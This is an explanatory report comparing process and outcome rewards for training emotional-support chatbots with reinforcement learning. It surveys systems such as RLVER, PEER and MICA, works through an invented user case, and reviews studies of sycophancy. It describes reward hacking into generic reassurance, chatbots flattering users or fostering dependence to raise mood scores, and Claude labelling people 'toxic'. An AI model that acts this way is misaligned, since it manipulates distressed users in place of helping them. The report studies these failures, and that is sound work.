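# Rewarding How a Supporter Talks or How the User Feels: Process and Outcome Supervision in Emotional-Support AI

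## Two ways to reward a supportive chatbot

An emotional-support chatbot is a language model that talks with people who are upset, lonely or under strain. Developers increasingly train these chatbots by reinforcement learning, in which the model holds many conversations, each conversation gets a score called the reward, and training makes the behavior that led to higher scores more likely. A *process reward* is based on what the chatbot does, such as whether it listened or asked about the right thing. An *outcome reward* is based on the results of that behavior. An outcome reward computed from the user's mood, distress, satisfaction or approval is a *user-state reward*.

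Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend, generally argue for rewarding process because training on outcomes reinforces whatever produces them, which can include manipulating the person whose feelings determine the score. In emotional support, flattery can lift a person's mood as well as help can, which is a reason not to reward mood. But rewarding process is also difficult, because good conduct is hard to define.

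### Emotional support and the missing answer key

*Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) defined the task that most of this work builds on. A person arrives with a negative emotion, which they rate for intensity from 1 to 5, and the problem causing it. The supporter, who knows neither in advance, has to identify the problem, comfort the person, and then offer suggestions or information they can act on. The researchers modelled the task on help between friends or peers rather than professional counselling, so they left out techniques they thought too difficult for an average person, such as challenging irrational beliefs. They kept seven strategies: questions, restatement, reflection of feelings (telling the person what they seem to be feeling), self-disclosure, reassurance, suggestions and information.

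Their account of success treats two tests as one. A conversation is effective if the user's emotion is less intense at the end, "or more concretely" if the supporter identifies the problem, comforts the user and offers solutions or suggestions. The first test concerns the user's state, and the second concerns the supporter's conduct. A conversation can pass only one of them, since a user may cheer up although the supporter never identified the problem, or stay miserable after the supporter has done all three things.

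Neither test can be scored against a known correct answer. In mathematics, a program can compare the model's answer with the correct one, and in coding it can run the model's code against tests. *Echo-N1* (2025), a report on a companion chatbot trained with reinforcement learning, contrasts those fields with empathetic conversation, where quality is subjective and depends on context. Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, add that the right reply changes within a single conversation. A user may want reassurance first, then understanding, and only then practical guidance. There are many good ways to reply to someone whose marriage is ending, and no complete list of them for a program to check. The reward therefore has to come from a person's opinion or a model's.

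### How the training works

In *RLVER* (2025), Wang, Ma and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, by having it talk to a *simulated user*, a second language model that plays the person seeking support. Each simulated user has a persona, a backstory, a stated goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After every reply from the chatbot, the second model estimates how the reply would make its character feel, updates an emotion score between 0 and 100, and writes the character's next message. The conversation ends when the character's goal is met, when the score falls to zero, or after ten turns. The final emotion score, divided by 100, is the reward for the whole conversation.

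On a benchmark of similar conversations, the model's score rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of the best commercial model the team tested. But by default DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and the test, so the result mostly shows that the chatbot learned to satisfy this kind of simulated user. Wang and colleagues report that the emotion score correlates strongly with a standard questionnaire on relationship quality and with ratings of empathy in single utterances. These correlations give some reason to trust the score as a measure of empathy, but less reason to think a real person would react as the simulated user does.

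Developers use simulated users anyway, because training needs thousands of conversations and few people would want a half-trained chatbot to practise on someone in distress. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes a common arrangement, in which developers train the simulator first and then freeze it while they train the chatbot. The chatbot reads the simulated user's messages, but training adjusts only the probabilities of the chatbot's own words.

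An algorithm then has to turn the scores into changes in the model. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced one that developers still use widely, known as PPO. It alternates between collecting samples of behaviour and updating the model on them. For each choice the model made, PPO estimates an *advantage*, A: how much better things went than expected. Choices with a positive advantage become more probable and choices with a negative one less so. Large updates tend to wreck the model, so PPO limits them. If ρ is the new probability of a choice divided by its old probability, PPO maximizes the average of

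min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where "clip" holds ρ within the stated range and ε is a small number such as 0.2. Once a well-scored choice has become 20% more probable than it was at the start of the round, the formula gives no further credit for raising it. On seven simulated robotics tasks this limit made the difference between an average score of 0.82 and one of −0.39, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0.

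In a language model the choices are words or pieces of words, and PPO needs a second model, often about as large as the first, to estimate how well things should have gone. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does without the second model. It samples several answers to the same prompt, 64 of them in the original experiments on mathematics, and takes their average reward as the expectation. The advantage of answer i is

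Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

where Rᵢ is the answer's reward. In support training the group can consist of whole conversations. Standard GRPO then gives every turn in a conversation the same credit, as *EIBench* (2026) points out, so a hurtful third reply in a conversation that ended well gets reinforced along with everything else. When Wang and colleagues tried both algorithms, GRPO gave the steadier gains and PPO reached the higher peak (79.2 against 72.0).

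PPO and GRPO both use only the reward score, so the update is the same whether the score is high because the chatbot understood the user or because it told the user what they wanted to hear. This creates *optimization pressure*, the tendency of training to find and reinforce whatever raises the reward, intended or not.

### Judges, rubrics and fidelity codes

The *judge* is the person or model whose scores become the reward. In RLVER, the simulated user is also the judge. For a process reward, the judge usually applies a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. In the usual method, described in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026), the judge scores the response on each criterion, multiplies each score by a weight, and adds up the results. The designers choose the criteria and weights or train another model to choose them. Huang and colleagues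 trained a model to write a new rubric at every turn, with weights for understanding the user's situation, validating the user's feelings and strengthening the user's ability to act.

Whether a support chatbot appears to have improved depends partly on which model judges it. Huang and colleagues tested a chatbot trained by the RLVER method on one benchmark with three judge models. It succeeded in 22% of conversations under DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in 24% under Gemini-2.5-Pro and in none under GPT-5.5, although its average score was highest under GPT-5.5.

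A *fidelity code* is a standard scheme that trained raters use to score how well a human counsellor carries out a given therapy. Supervisors use the scores to show counsellors where they are going wrong. The Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code (MITI) covers motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that draws out the client's own reasons for changing a habit such as drinking. According to *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity (MITI) code 4.2*, a page by CASAA, the addiction research centre that publishes the code, raters go through 20 minutes of a session once, rating the counsellor from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including empathy, and counting ten kinds of utterance. *The MIPAM trial*, a study of telephone counselling to get older adults to be more active, recorded its counsellors to give them feedback, and counted them as proficient if their median ratings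 reached 4 and they offered more reflections than questions. The counterpart for cognitive behavioural therapy is the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS). When 45 trained clinicians used it to score the same session for the Beck Institute, they gave nearly as many different scores. Fidelity scores are close to process rewards, and some developers have tried training chatbots on them.

### Reward hacking

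*Reward hacking* is getting a high reward through behaviour that the designers would reject if they understood it. A model can do this without intending to. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, trace it to the gap between what designers want and the simpler score that stands in for it. Early in training, the score and the quality designers want usually rise together. Under stronger optimization, the model moves towards kinds of output that the judge assigning the score has seldom encountered, and superficial signs of quality start to dominate the score. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Models may learn to write longer answers because judges tend to give them higher scores. They may also learn sycophancy, which is agreeing with users because agreement scores well.

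Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a system that looked for defects and gave reasons, which a model judge graded. After a revision to its instructions made the system adopt vocabulary that the judge rewarded, the share of its reasons that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but its precision in identifying defects did not change. This case involved written instructions rather than retraining, but the mechanism is the same.

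A faulty score does damage when it ranks a worse reply above a better one. A judge that adds ten points to every reply still ranks them correctly, as Wahi notes, so optimizing against it pushes the chatbot toward better replies. A judge may misrank replies because the score omits something that matters, or because the judge assesses one of the included criteria badly. Adding a criterion may repair an omission, but it will not help a judge that mistakes stock phrases for empathy.

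Support training has produced at least a mild version of this. RLVER trained some models to write out their reasoning before each reply and others to reply directly. It reports that the models that replied directly tended to settle into safe, generic lines such as "I'm here for you". Under PPO, their benchmark score still rose from 13.3 to 61.7, so the reward evidently allowed plenty of generic reassurance.

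### An invented case: Dana

Dana, a hypothetical user, tells a support chatbot that she wants to cut off her sister and that she is drinking to sleep. Her mood is 30 on a scale from 0 to 100. The chatbot, still in training, produces two candidate replies. In reply A, it agrees with her about her sister and promises always to be there. In reply B, it reflects her hurt and asks about the drinking. Her mood would rise to 70 after A and to 50 after B.

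Suppose the user-state reward is her mood after the reply, divided by 100, and the process reward comes from a rubric that gives equal weight to whether the reply reflects what she feels and whether it asks about the drinking.

| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Mood before and after | 30 → 70 | 30 → 50 |
| User-state reward | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Process reward | 0 | 1 |
| GRPO advantage under the user-state reward | +1 | −1 |
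| GRPO advantage under the process reward | −1 | +1 |
| How Dana is a month later | unknown | unknown |

The two rewards push the model in opposite directions with equal strength, because GRPO's advantages for a group of only two replies are always +1 and −1, however small the gap between the scores. Larger groups preserve more of the differences. Training with the user-state reward makes the model more likely to agree and promise permanent company the next time someone writes in Dana's state, while training with the process reward makes it more likely to use reflection and ask about drinking.

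The table shows that B meets two criteria somebody chose, but not that B is better for Dana, though most counsellors would probably prefer it. Her sister may be cruel, and Dana may need an ally. The question about drinking may embarrass her so much that she never writes again. On the other hand, the forty points she gains from A may be gone by morning, or she may learn to spend her nights drinking and talking to a chatbot. A score for how she is a month later would also be an outcome reward, and a much better one than her mood tonight, but a simulated Dana can't be scored after the conversation ends.

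The rubric also does not cover promises, so a third reply that reflected her hurt, asked about the drinking and then promised to always be there would get full marks. If the promise is the harmful part of A, training on this rubric would not discourage it.

Dana's case leaves open when rewarding a chatbot's conduct reduces the pressure on it to manipulate users, and when it merely builds in the mistakes of whoever defined good conduct.

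## What counts as process and what counts as outcome

Dana's two rewards were easy to tell apart, because one came from a rubric about the chatbot's replies and the other from her mood. Published systems are harder to sort. Researchers use "process reward" loosely, and some of them apply it to rewards computed entirely from the user's state. The term covers four separate questions:

1. Does the judge score the chatbot's conduct or the user's state?
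2. Does the chatbot get a score after every turn, or once at the end?
3. Does the judge see what happened after a reply before scoring it?
4. How long is the *credit horizon*, meaning how many later steps' rewards count toward reinforcing an earlier step?

Here, a process reward scores the supporter's conduct, and an outcome reward scores the user's state. The timing of the score doesn't affect which type it is, though the two are easy to confuse. A supervisor who grades a counsellor's technique only once, after hearing the whole tape, is giving a process reward. If a program scores the user's mood, that is an outcome reward even when it does so after every message.

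Knowing how things turned out may influence a judge's score, so it matters what the judge sees. *Foresight approval* is a score for how good a step looks in advance, from a judge who hasn't seen what followed. A simple test for this property is to keep the chatbot's words the same, change what the user does next, and see whether the score changes.

Developers usually set the credit horizon with a discount, γ, between 0 and 1. If rₜ is the reward at turn t, training tries to raise the return

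Rₜ = rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0, a reply gets credit only for its own score, while with γ = 0.95, a reward ten turns later still counts for 60% of its value. This horizon matters even when every score measures the supporter's conduct. If a rubric gives points for comforting a distressed user, then under a long horizon, a reply that keeps the user distressed also earns credit for the comforting that follows. Training would reinforce that reply as long as it looked harmless to the judge. MONA is a training method meant to prevent such multi-turn plans by cutting the horizon to a single step.

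### Step-by-step feedback in mathematics

The terms "process" and "outcome" became established in work on mathematics. In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind trained language models on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. Outcome-based feedback was based only on the final number, while process-based feedback covered the written reasoning, in which people marked the first mistake. The two methods were about equally good at producing correct final answers, but getting the steps right as well required process-based feedback or a reward model that had learned to imitate it. The team's best combination of methods reduced wrong final answers from 16.8% in the best earlier system to 12.7%, and the share of correct-answer solutions containing a faulty step from 14.0% to 3.4%.

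Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI used competition problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). Their labellers marked 800,000 steps, in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, as correct, incorrect or neutral. The team trained one reward model on these marks and another on final answers, then used each to pick the best of 1,860 candidate solutions to each of 500 test problems. The model trained on steps picked a correct solution 78.2% of the time and the one trained on answers 72.4%, while taking the most common answer gave 69.6%. Because the two models had learned from different sets of solutions, the team also ran smaller matched experiments, in which step labels again did better. But the team used the reward models only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the solver, so these results give no direct evidence about what a model learns when step scores are its reward.

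The distinctions between the four questions hardly matter in algebra. A labeller judges the model's own work at every step and doesn't need to know how the solution ends, because an invalid step stays invalid even if the final answer is correct. The model also writes that final answer, which is the outcome, whereas in emotional support the outcome is how the user feels.

Labelling steps by hand is expensive, so some later methods derive step scores from final answers instead. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) scores a step by having a model finish the solution several times from that point and counting how many attempts reach the right answer. If six of eight succeed, the step scores 0.75. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model on final answers alone, then extracts a score for each piece of the solution from it.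 Both papers call these scores process rewards, although the information in them comes from outcomes. In mathematics this is mostly harmless, since a step that reliably leads to the right answer is usually a good step. The same method applied to Dana's conversation would score a flattering reply by how cheerful she was later. It would identify which flattery had cheered her up, and do so more precisely than a single score at the end could.

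### How current support systems answer

*PEER* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies the terms "process" and "outcome" to emotional support. Its chatbot writes three reasoning steps before each reply: what the conversation has been about, what the user is feeling, and which support strategy to use. A reward model gives half a point for each step it judges correct and half a point if the reply is at least as good as a reference reply. A further point depends on including all the parts. *PEER* calls the steps process and the reply outcome, as a mathematician would. In this report, the reply also counts as process because it is part of the supporter's conduct. The training conversations already exist, so no user responds to the chatbot's replies, and the reward doesn't include any user's reaction.

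PEER's judge misses many of the errors it is meant to catch. On held-out conversations it caught 67% of the faulty analyses of the conversation, but only 30% of the wrong readings of the user's emotions and 43% of the badly chosen strategies. A chatbot that misreads a user's feelings will therefore usually keep its half point. Training still improved the mood of simulated users, even though their mood had played no part in the reward. Wang and colleagues report that the average final mood in one test rose from 26 after supervised training to 74 after reinforcement learning, and to 85 when they also penalized repetitive replies.

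The reward in *MIThinker* is further still from the user. Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026), in *MIThinker*, train a small model to write a counsellor's private thought, which a larger model then turns into a reply. They took recorded sessions of motivational interviewing and had a language model reconstruct what the counsellor might have been thinking before each reply. The reward has three parts, each worth up to one point:

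- whether the thought covers everything it should;
- whether it matches the reconstruction in its choice of strategy and its reading of the client's beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions and trust;
- how reasonable it looks to a general-purpose reward model.

The reward calculation does not include the client's later response. Its standard is a guess about what one counsellor had in mind, inferred from what that counsellor then said, so the reward favours doing what the counsellor did, including any mistakes. Experts who checked a sample of these reconstructions estimated that their average accuracy was somewhat above 70%.

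Zhang, An and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSAGE*, mix conduct and outcome in one formula. Their system takes a client through the eleven stages of a first session of cognitive behavioural therapy. At each turn it picks one of seven intentions, such as giving support or clarifying, and a language model writes the words. The reward is

R = 0.5 × relevance + 0.5 × self-disclosure − a small penalty for time spent in the stage

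Relevance is a process measure because it assesses whether the counsellor's reply follows from what the client said and serves the goal of the stage. Self-disclosure is an outcome measure because it counts the client's first-person pronouns and mentions of topics such as family and work, but it does not measure mood. The count would rise even if a client wrote "I told you I don't want to talk about my family".

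DeepSAGE, which was rewarded partly for eliciting self-disclosure, drew more of it from simulated clients than any of six alternatives did. Results on distress were mixed. Among simulated clients with depression, distress fell most with a plain language model told to act as a supportive counsellor (0.93 against 0.79 for DeepSAGE, not a statistically significant difference). In a safety test with disclosures of suicidal thoughts or abuse, DeepSAGE consistently chose to look for distorted thinking because none of its seven intentions was to refer anyone to crisis help.

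The system that departs furthest from the everyday meaning of "process" is one whose inventors use the word. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, describe their method, whose code carries the name MAPO, as process-level supervision. They represent what a simulated user still needs as three numbers, x, y and z, which stand for being understood, being comforted and being helped to act. The user's distance from a fully supported state is φ = √(x² + y² + z²), and the reward at each turn is the fall in that distance:

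rₜ = φₜ₋₁ − φₜ

The judge scores every turn, but the scores track the user's state. It is less clear whether the judge sees the user's response to a reply before scoring it. Zhang and colleagues say in one place that the judge scores each reply, and in another that it weighs the reply against the emotional shift it produced. In a sample conversation about learning to park, eleven of the twelve replies got identical marks. The other reply got much higher marks for comfort and for encouragement. It told the user that her driving licence was now a medal, and she answered that the word had struck her "right in the heart". Her reaction may have set the score if the judge had read her answer; otherwise, the judge was predicting how she would react.

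The table sets these systems beside RLVER, which rewards a simulated user's final mood.

| System | What the judge scores | When | Sees what followed? | Credit horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEER | Conduct: reasoning steps and reply | Every reply | No | That reply |
| MIThinker | Conduct: the private thought | Every thought | No | That thought |
| DeepSAGE | Both: fit of the reply, client's self-disclosure | Every turn | Partly | Whole session, γ = 0.99 |
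| MICA | User's state | Every turn | Unclear | Whole conversation, γ = 0.95, with half the weight on the immediate reward |
| RLVER | User's state | Once, at the end | Yes | Whole conversation |

Other methods besides MICA also score the user's feelings turn by turn. *Facilitating Multi-turn Emotional Support Conversation with Positive Emotion Elicitation* (2023) describes a reward based partly on the user's emotion in the next turn. This reward tolerates emotional ups and downs more early in the conversation than late. In task-oriented dialogue, where the user wants something done rather than comfort, *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) proposes rewarding a reply for how much it improves the user's emotion compared with other replies to the same message.

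Turn-by-turn scores of a user's progress are still outcome scores. Suppose the user's distance from the supported state goes from 10 to 8, up to 9, and then down to 3. The rewards are 2, −1 and 6, which add up to 7, the same as 10 − 3. Without discounting (γ = 1), the middle terms always cancel, so the total depends only on where the user started and ended. The same behaviour is therefore best under the turn-by-turn reward and a single score at the end, even if that behaviour is flattery. MICA's discount gives early gains somewhat more weight than late ones, but the reward still depends on how the user is doing.

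Turn-by-turn scoring changes how efficiently training finds the behaviour that earns reward. Zhang and colleagues also trained the same model with ordinary GRPO on the sum of the same rewards. The model's score on their main benchmark rose from 15.7 to 28.2 with the summed reward and to 58.2 with their own method. More precise credit is good if the user's state in the conversation is the right target, but otherwise it would presumably strengthen flattery as readily as empathy. Moving all the weight from the immediate reward to the long-run return also lengthened test conversations from about 27 turns to 32.

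Some outcomes are better targets than mood. *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* (2026) describes a final score for support conversations that includes both emotional improvement and whether the user ends up with a feasible plan. Training raised the plan score from 2.36 to 2.68 but barely changed the emotion score, so a reward based on mood alone would have captured almost none of the improvement.

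### The MITI as a score for conduct

Human counselling has older and better-tested measures of conduct, including the MITI. Raters use it to score the whole session on four scales, called the *global scores*. Two of them, partnership and empathy, concern the relationship. The other two are cultivating change talk (what clients say in favour of changing) and softening sustain talk (what they say in favour of carrying on as they are).

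Two formulas summarize the counts of utterances:

reflection-to-question ratio = (simple reflections + complex reflections) / questions

share of complex reflections = complex reflections / (simple reflections + complex reflections)

A simple reflection restates what the client said and adds little. If Dana says she drinks to get to sleep, a simple reflection would be "You've been using alcohol to sleep." A complex reflection would be "You're worn out, and a drink is the only thing that switches the day off," because it adds meaning she did not put into words.

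A session with 6 simple reflections, 6 complex reflections and 8 questions has a ratio of reflections to questions of 12/8 = 1.5, and the complex share of its reflections is 6/12 = 50%. *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues, 2026) uses thresholds of 1 for a fair ratio and 2 for a good one, and 40% for a fair complex share and 50% for a good one. The counsellor in this session is therefore fair on the ratio and good on the complex share. Dropping any two questions and changing nothing else would make the ratio good, because the formulas don't measure whether a question was worth asking.

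In tests by Yang and colleagues, GPT-4o with a plain counselling prompt had a ratio of 0.28 because it kept asking questions. With thoughts from MIThinker, the ratio rose to 1.17, close to the 1.28 of good human sessions, even though the reward did not include these counts. Most of the gain appeared after supervised training, before any reinforcement learning.

Jha and colleagues gave models a detailed prompt refined for motivational interviewing and had them rewrite the counsellor's lines in 34 real clinical sessions. The three models tested this way had ratios above 2.8, against 1.2 for the addiction psychiatrist who ran the sessions. Their complex share was as high as 96%, against the psychiatrist's 39%, which is just below the threshold for fair. The models also used between 27 and 46 words per turn, while the psychiatrist used 7. The models may be better at motivational interviewing,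 or they may just produce elaborate reflections easily, which the formulas favour. The experiment can't show which, because the client's lines were fixed and no client responded to what the models wrote.

Freezing the client had one advantage, since differences in the scores could only come from the counsellor. That is harder to guarantee in an ordinary session, and hardest for cultivating change talk. This measure covers how well the counsellor draws out the client's own reasons to change, but the rater hears both people. Suppose two counsellors ask, in the same words, "What would be different if you could sleep without a drink?" One client says she would be awake for breakfast with her kids. The other says "Nothing." If the first counsellor gets a 4 and the second a 3, the difference is due to the clients' answers.

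*Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual* 4.2 (Moyers, Manuel and Ernst, 2014) addresses a similar problem in the companion rating, softening sustain talk, by telling raters that counsellors may score high even if the client voices no sustain talk. For change talk, Yang and colleagues asked their experts to rate separately whether the counsellor had succeeded in eliciting it. Raters could still be impressed by a cooperative client under either approach, so cultivating change talk is best classed as a process score that may partly reflect outcome. Researchers could measure how much it does by holding the counsellor's words fixed and varying the client's answers, or avoid the problem by having raters score each of the counsellor's lines before reading the client's reply.

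If clients' statements slightly affect the rating, that is a minor problem for a supervisor training human counsellors. But a chatbot trained on the rating would be rewarded for anything that gets clients to say they want to change, including pressuring them. The partnership rating should be lower when the chatbot pressures clients, provided the rater notices.

### When the best-scoring action is the best action

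A score that really is about conduct can still reward the wrong conduct. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, state exactly when maximizing a process reward also gives the best outcome. Let h be the conversation so far and a the next action. Let Q_S(h, a) be the highest total process reward, discounted by γ, that the model can expect if it takes action a and then does as well as possible by that reward. Let Q_out(h, a) be the best final outcome it can expect after a. Write A_S(h) and A_out(h) for the sets of actions with the highest values of each. Then every behaviour that maximizes the process reward also maximizes the outcome if and only if

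A_S(h) ⊆ A_out(h) for every history h

Whatever has happened so far, every action that scores highest on the process reward must also be among the best for the outcome. The process and outcome values need not be equal. This statement is close to a definition and its proof is short, but it distinguishes two kinds of failure. In a reversal, an action with a worse outcome scores higher on the process reward than all others. In a tie, an action with a worse outcome shares the highest score with the best action, and training may settle on either.

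Suppose the chatbot can either ask Dana about her drinking or promise always to be there. The outcome, how well she is doing a month later, would be 0.6 if it asks and 0.4 if it promises. The rubric gives the question 1 point now and 2 points on the next turn, because her answer gives the chatbot something real to reflect back. The promise gets 1.5 points now for warmth and none on the next turn. With the next turn's points discounted by γ, the process value of asking is 1 + 2γ and that of promising is 1.5.

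| Discount γ | Ask about drinking | Promise to be there | Ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | Reversed |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Tied |
| 0.95 | 2.9 | 1.5 | Agrees with the outcome |

The rubric is the same in every row. Only the credit horizon differs, and that alone decides whether training favours the better action.

Wu and colleagues found this pattern in small artificial tasks, where a model chooses which tools to consult before guessing a hidden answer and the best strategy can be worked out exactly. With γ = 0, models trained on step scores behaved short-sightedly. As γ rose they moved toward the best strategy, and the condition first held on every test history somewhere between 0.90 and 0.95. These tasks are very different from counselling, but they show a trade-off in shortening the horizon. Doing so removes the incentive to plan manipulation over several turns, but also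 the incentive to ask an awkward question that helps later, unless the judge gives credit for it in advance. In Dana's case, a judge who understood where the question was leading could award it all 3 points at once, and the ordering would be right even with γ = 0. When the horizon is short, credit for later benefits has to come from foresight approval, which is limited by how well the judge can predict them.

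Wu and colleagues prove that the condition holds if the judge's process value, put on the same scale as the outcome, is always off by less than half the gap between the best action and the next best. For Dana the gap is 0.2, so the condition holds if every error is below 0.1. When two replies are almost equally good, the margin for error is close to zero, but choosing the worse one does little harm.

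A judge who reads only the latest message may be unable to tell two situations apart. Dana might write "I'm off to bed" after chatting about a long shift, or after mentioning that she drinks to sleep. The judge has to rank the possible replies the same way both times, so if the right reply differs, the ranking is wrong in at least one case, however careful the scoring.

The condition applies to any outcome, including a bad one. A process score that always favoured whatever made Dana happiest that evening would satisfy it perfectly, with her evening mood as the outcome. To define a blind spot, the outcome has to be one that matters to the user. Let Q_W(h, a) be how well the user can expect to fare in the long run if the chatbot does a and then continues as well as it can. A *blind spot* is a pair of actions, a and b, at some point in a conversation, for which

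Q_W(h, a) > Q_W(h, b) and Q_S(h, a) ≤ Q_S(h, b)

Action a is better for the user, but the process score is either the same for both actions or higher for the other one.

With Q_W as the outcome, every failure of the ordering condition involves a blind spot, but not every blind spot involves such a failure. If a score misranks two poor replies but ranks a good one above both, a perfectly trained model will choose the good one, so the error is harmless. Real training rarely produces a perfect model, so misranking poor replies can still matter during training.

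Dana's original rubric gave full marks to a good reply with or without the added promise. This tie matters if the promise is bad for her, because the reward does nothing to discourage it. Whether the chatbot makes promises will then depend on something else, such as the habits it picked up before this training began.

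## How rewarding the user's state can train manipulation

A rubric that overlooks promises merely fails to discourage them, whereas a reward based on Dana's mood encourages them whenever they cheer her up. The general argument against user-state rewards has three premises:

1. The reward is the user's mood or approval.
2. A supporter can raise the user's mood or approval without helping, for example by agreeing, reassuring or avoiding hard subjects.
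3. Training finds behaviour of this kind and reinforces it.

Rewarding a chatbot for the user's state will therefore tend to teach it to please people in ways that do them no good, unless something else in the training prevents this.

Pleasing people isn't always manipulation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which gets around that process by deceiving them. Agreeing with Dana that her sister is cruel is honest support if the sister is cruel, but it is closer to manipulation if training has made the chatbot agree with anyone who sounds hurt, right or wrong. This can happen without the chatbot intending anything, and Dana can't tell the difference.

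The first premise is true of some systems, including RLVER. Meta and OpenAI have also trained chatbots partly on the reactions of real users. The other two premises need more evidence.

### Relief, satisfaction, benefit and dependence

"The user's state" can mean several things, and the argument is stronger against some than others. Dana gets *relief* if she is less upset at the end of the conversation than at the start. She is *satisfied* if she would give the conversation a thumbs-up. She gets a *lasting benefit* if, a month later, she is sleeping without a drink. She has become *dependent* if she can no longer get through a bad evening without the chatbot.

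Any of these can occur without the others. A conversation about her sister might leave Dana sadder but grateful, which is satisfaction without relief. The question about drinking might annoy her and still help her. Dependence is the hardest to detect, because a dependent user comes back every night and may well give high ratings.

Relief has some value in itself. Someone panicking at three in the morning is better off calm, even if nothing else in their life changes. But training on relief or satisfaction is a problem because it treats them as substitutes for lasting benefit.

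### Do people approve of replies that don't help them?

The best evidence for the second premise comes from experiments with real people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two, with a total of 1,604 participants. In the first, people read about a quarrel in which an online community had judged one party to be in the wrong. They then read an AI reply that either sided with that party or didn't, and answered questions from that party's point of view. In the second, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. The researchers had set it to endorse users' actions either about as often as commercial models did or less often.

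After talking to the sycophantic version, people rated how right they were about one point higher on a seven-point scale. Their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship fell by about half a point. They also rated the replies 9% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. One possible reason is that the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

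In the second experiment, Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned people to the two chatbots, and the one that left people less willing to make peace got better ratings. A developer who trained a chatbot on those ratings would have made it more like that one. The experiment measured intentions straight after one conversation about a fairly minor conflict, so we don't know who later apologised. Nobody could check who had been right either, and some of these people may have been correct to stop blaming themselves.

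There is similar evidence from ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for exchanges that could lead users to false beliefs, to value judgments that weren't really their own, or to actions they might regret. In some of these, Claude labelled a person in the user's life "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a thumbs-up more often than average.

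The most common severe problem appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, though rates were higher where people talked about relationships. The data are observational, and people who rate conversations may be unusual. But Sharma and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't rely on volunteers. They took a preference model, which imitates human judgments and supplies the reward during training, and had it score pairs of replies to invented requests. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, yet it sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher.

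The same study found signs of dependence. In one group of conversations, users repeatedly asked the chatbot what to text a romantic partner, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, and sent what it wrote with few or no changes. Some users who sent AI-drafted messages later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

### What RLVER's chatbot learned

RLVER is the clearest case of a reward for relief because its reward is e_T/100, where e_T is the simulated user's final emotion score. The training instructions described the chatbot as talking to a friend, with the goal of improving the friend's mood or bringing the two closer.

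Training raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on the Sentient Benchmark from 13.3 to 79.2. The share of conversations in which the user reached the top of the scale rose from 2% to 42%, and the share that ended below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. On everyday chat, which the training scenarios didn't cover, the score rose from 37.8 to 62.1. The model's score on a standard mathematics test fell only slightly, from 77.8 to 76.6. The training was effective, but whether it taught the model to help people depends largely on what the simulated users wanted.

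| What the simulated user wants | Training scenarios | Test scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| To hear that they are not at fault | 66 | 11 |
| Guidance in reflecting on themselves | 66 | 13 |
| A critical analysis of the problem | 66 | 12 |
| Deep empathy rather than simple comfort | 64 | 13 |
| Someone to listen while they vent | 63 | 12 |
| An analysis of why other people acted as they did | 60 | 11 |
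| Advice that really helps | 58 | 15 |
| Sincere praise for something they did | 57 | 13 |

About a quarter of the training users want praise or agreement that they did nothing wrong. A chatbot that works out what these users want and supplies it should do very well with them, whether or not the praise or agreement is deserved. Cheng and colleagues found that real people were drawn to the same kind of reply. But half the training users want self-reflection, analysis or advice, and plain flattery should work less well on them. A user-state reward therefore doesn't have to favour flattery if the users dislike it.

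The changes during training were also mixed. Wang and colleagues sorted the chatbot's replies by strategy throughout training. Praise became much more common, and in the most successful run "deep empathy" became more than eight times as frequent. Advice stayed rare in every run, though in that run it went from lowering users' moods to raising them. The team takes these results as a sign that the reward kept the model away from low-effort shortcuts, including advice. That seems generous, since praise takes less effort than good advice, and the "deep empathy" category includes talking about oneself in a way that agrees with the client's view. A user like Dana may need advice about drinking.

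Wang and colleagues give three main reasons to expect less reward hacking from their method:

- The emotion score comes with written reasoning based on the character's persona and goals, so it is easier to inspect than the output of an ordinary reward model.
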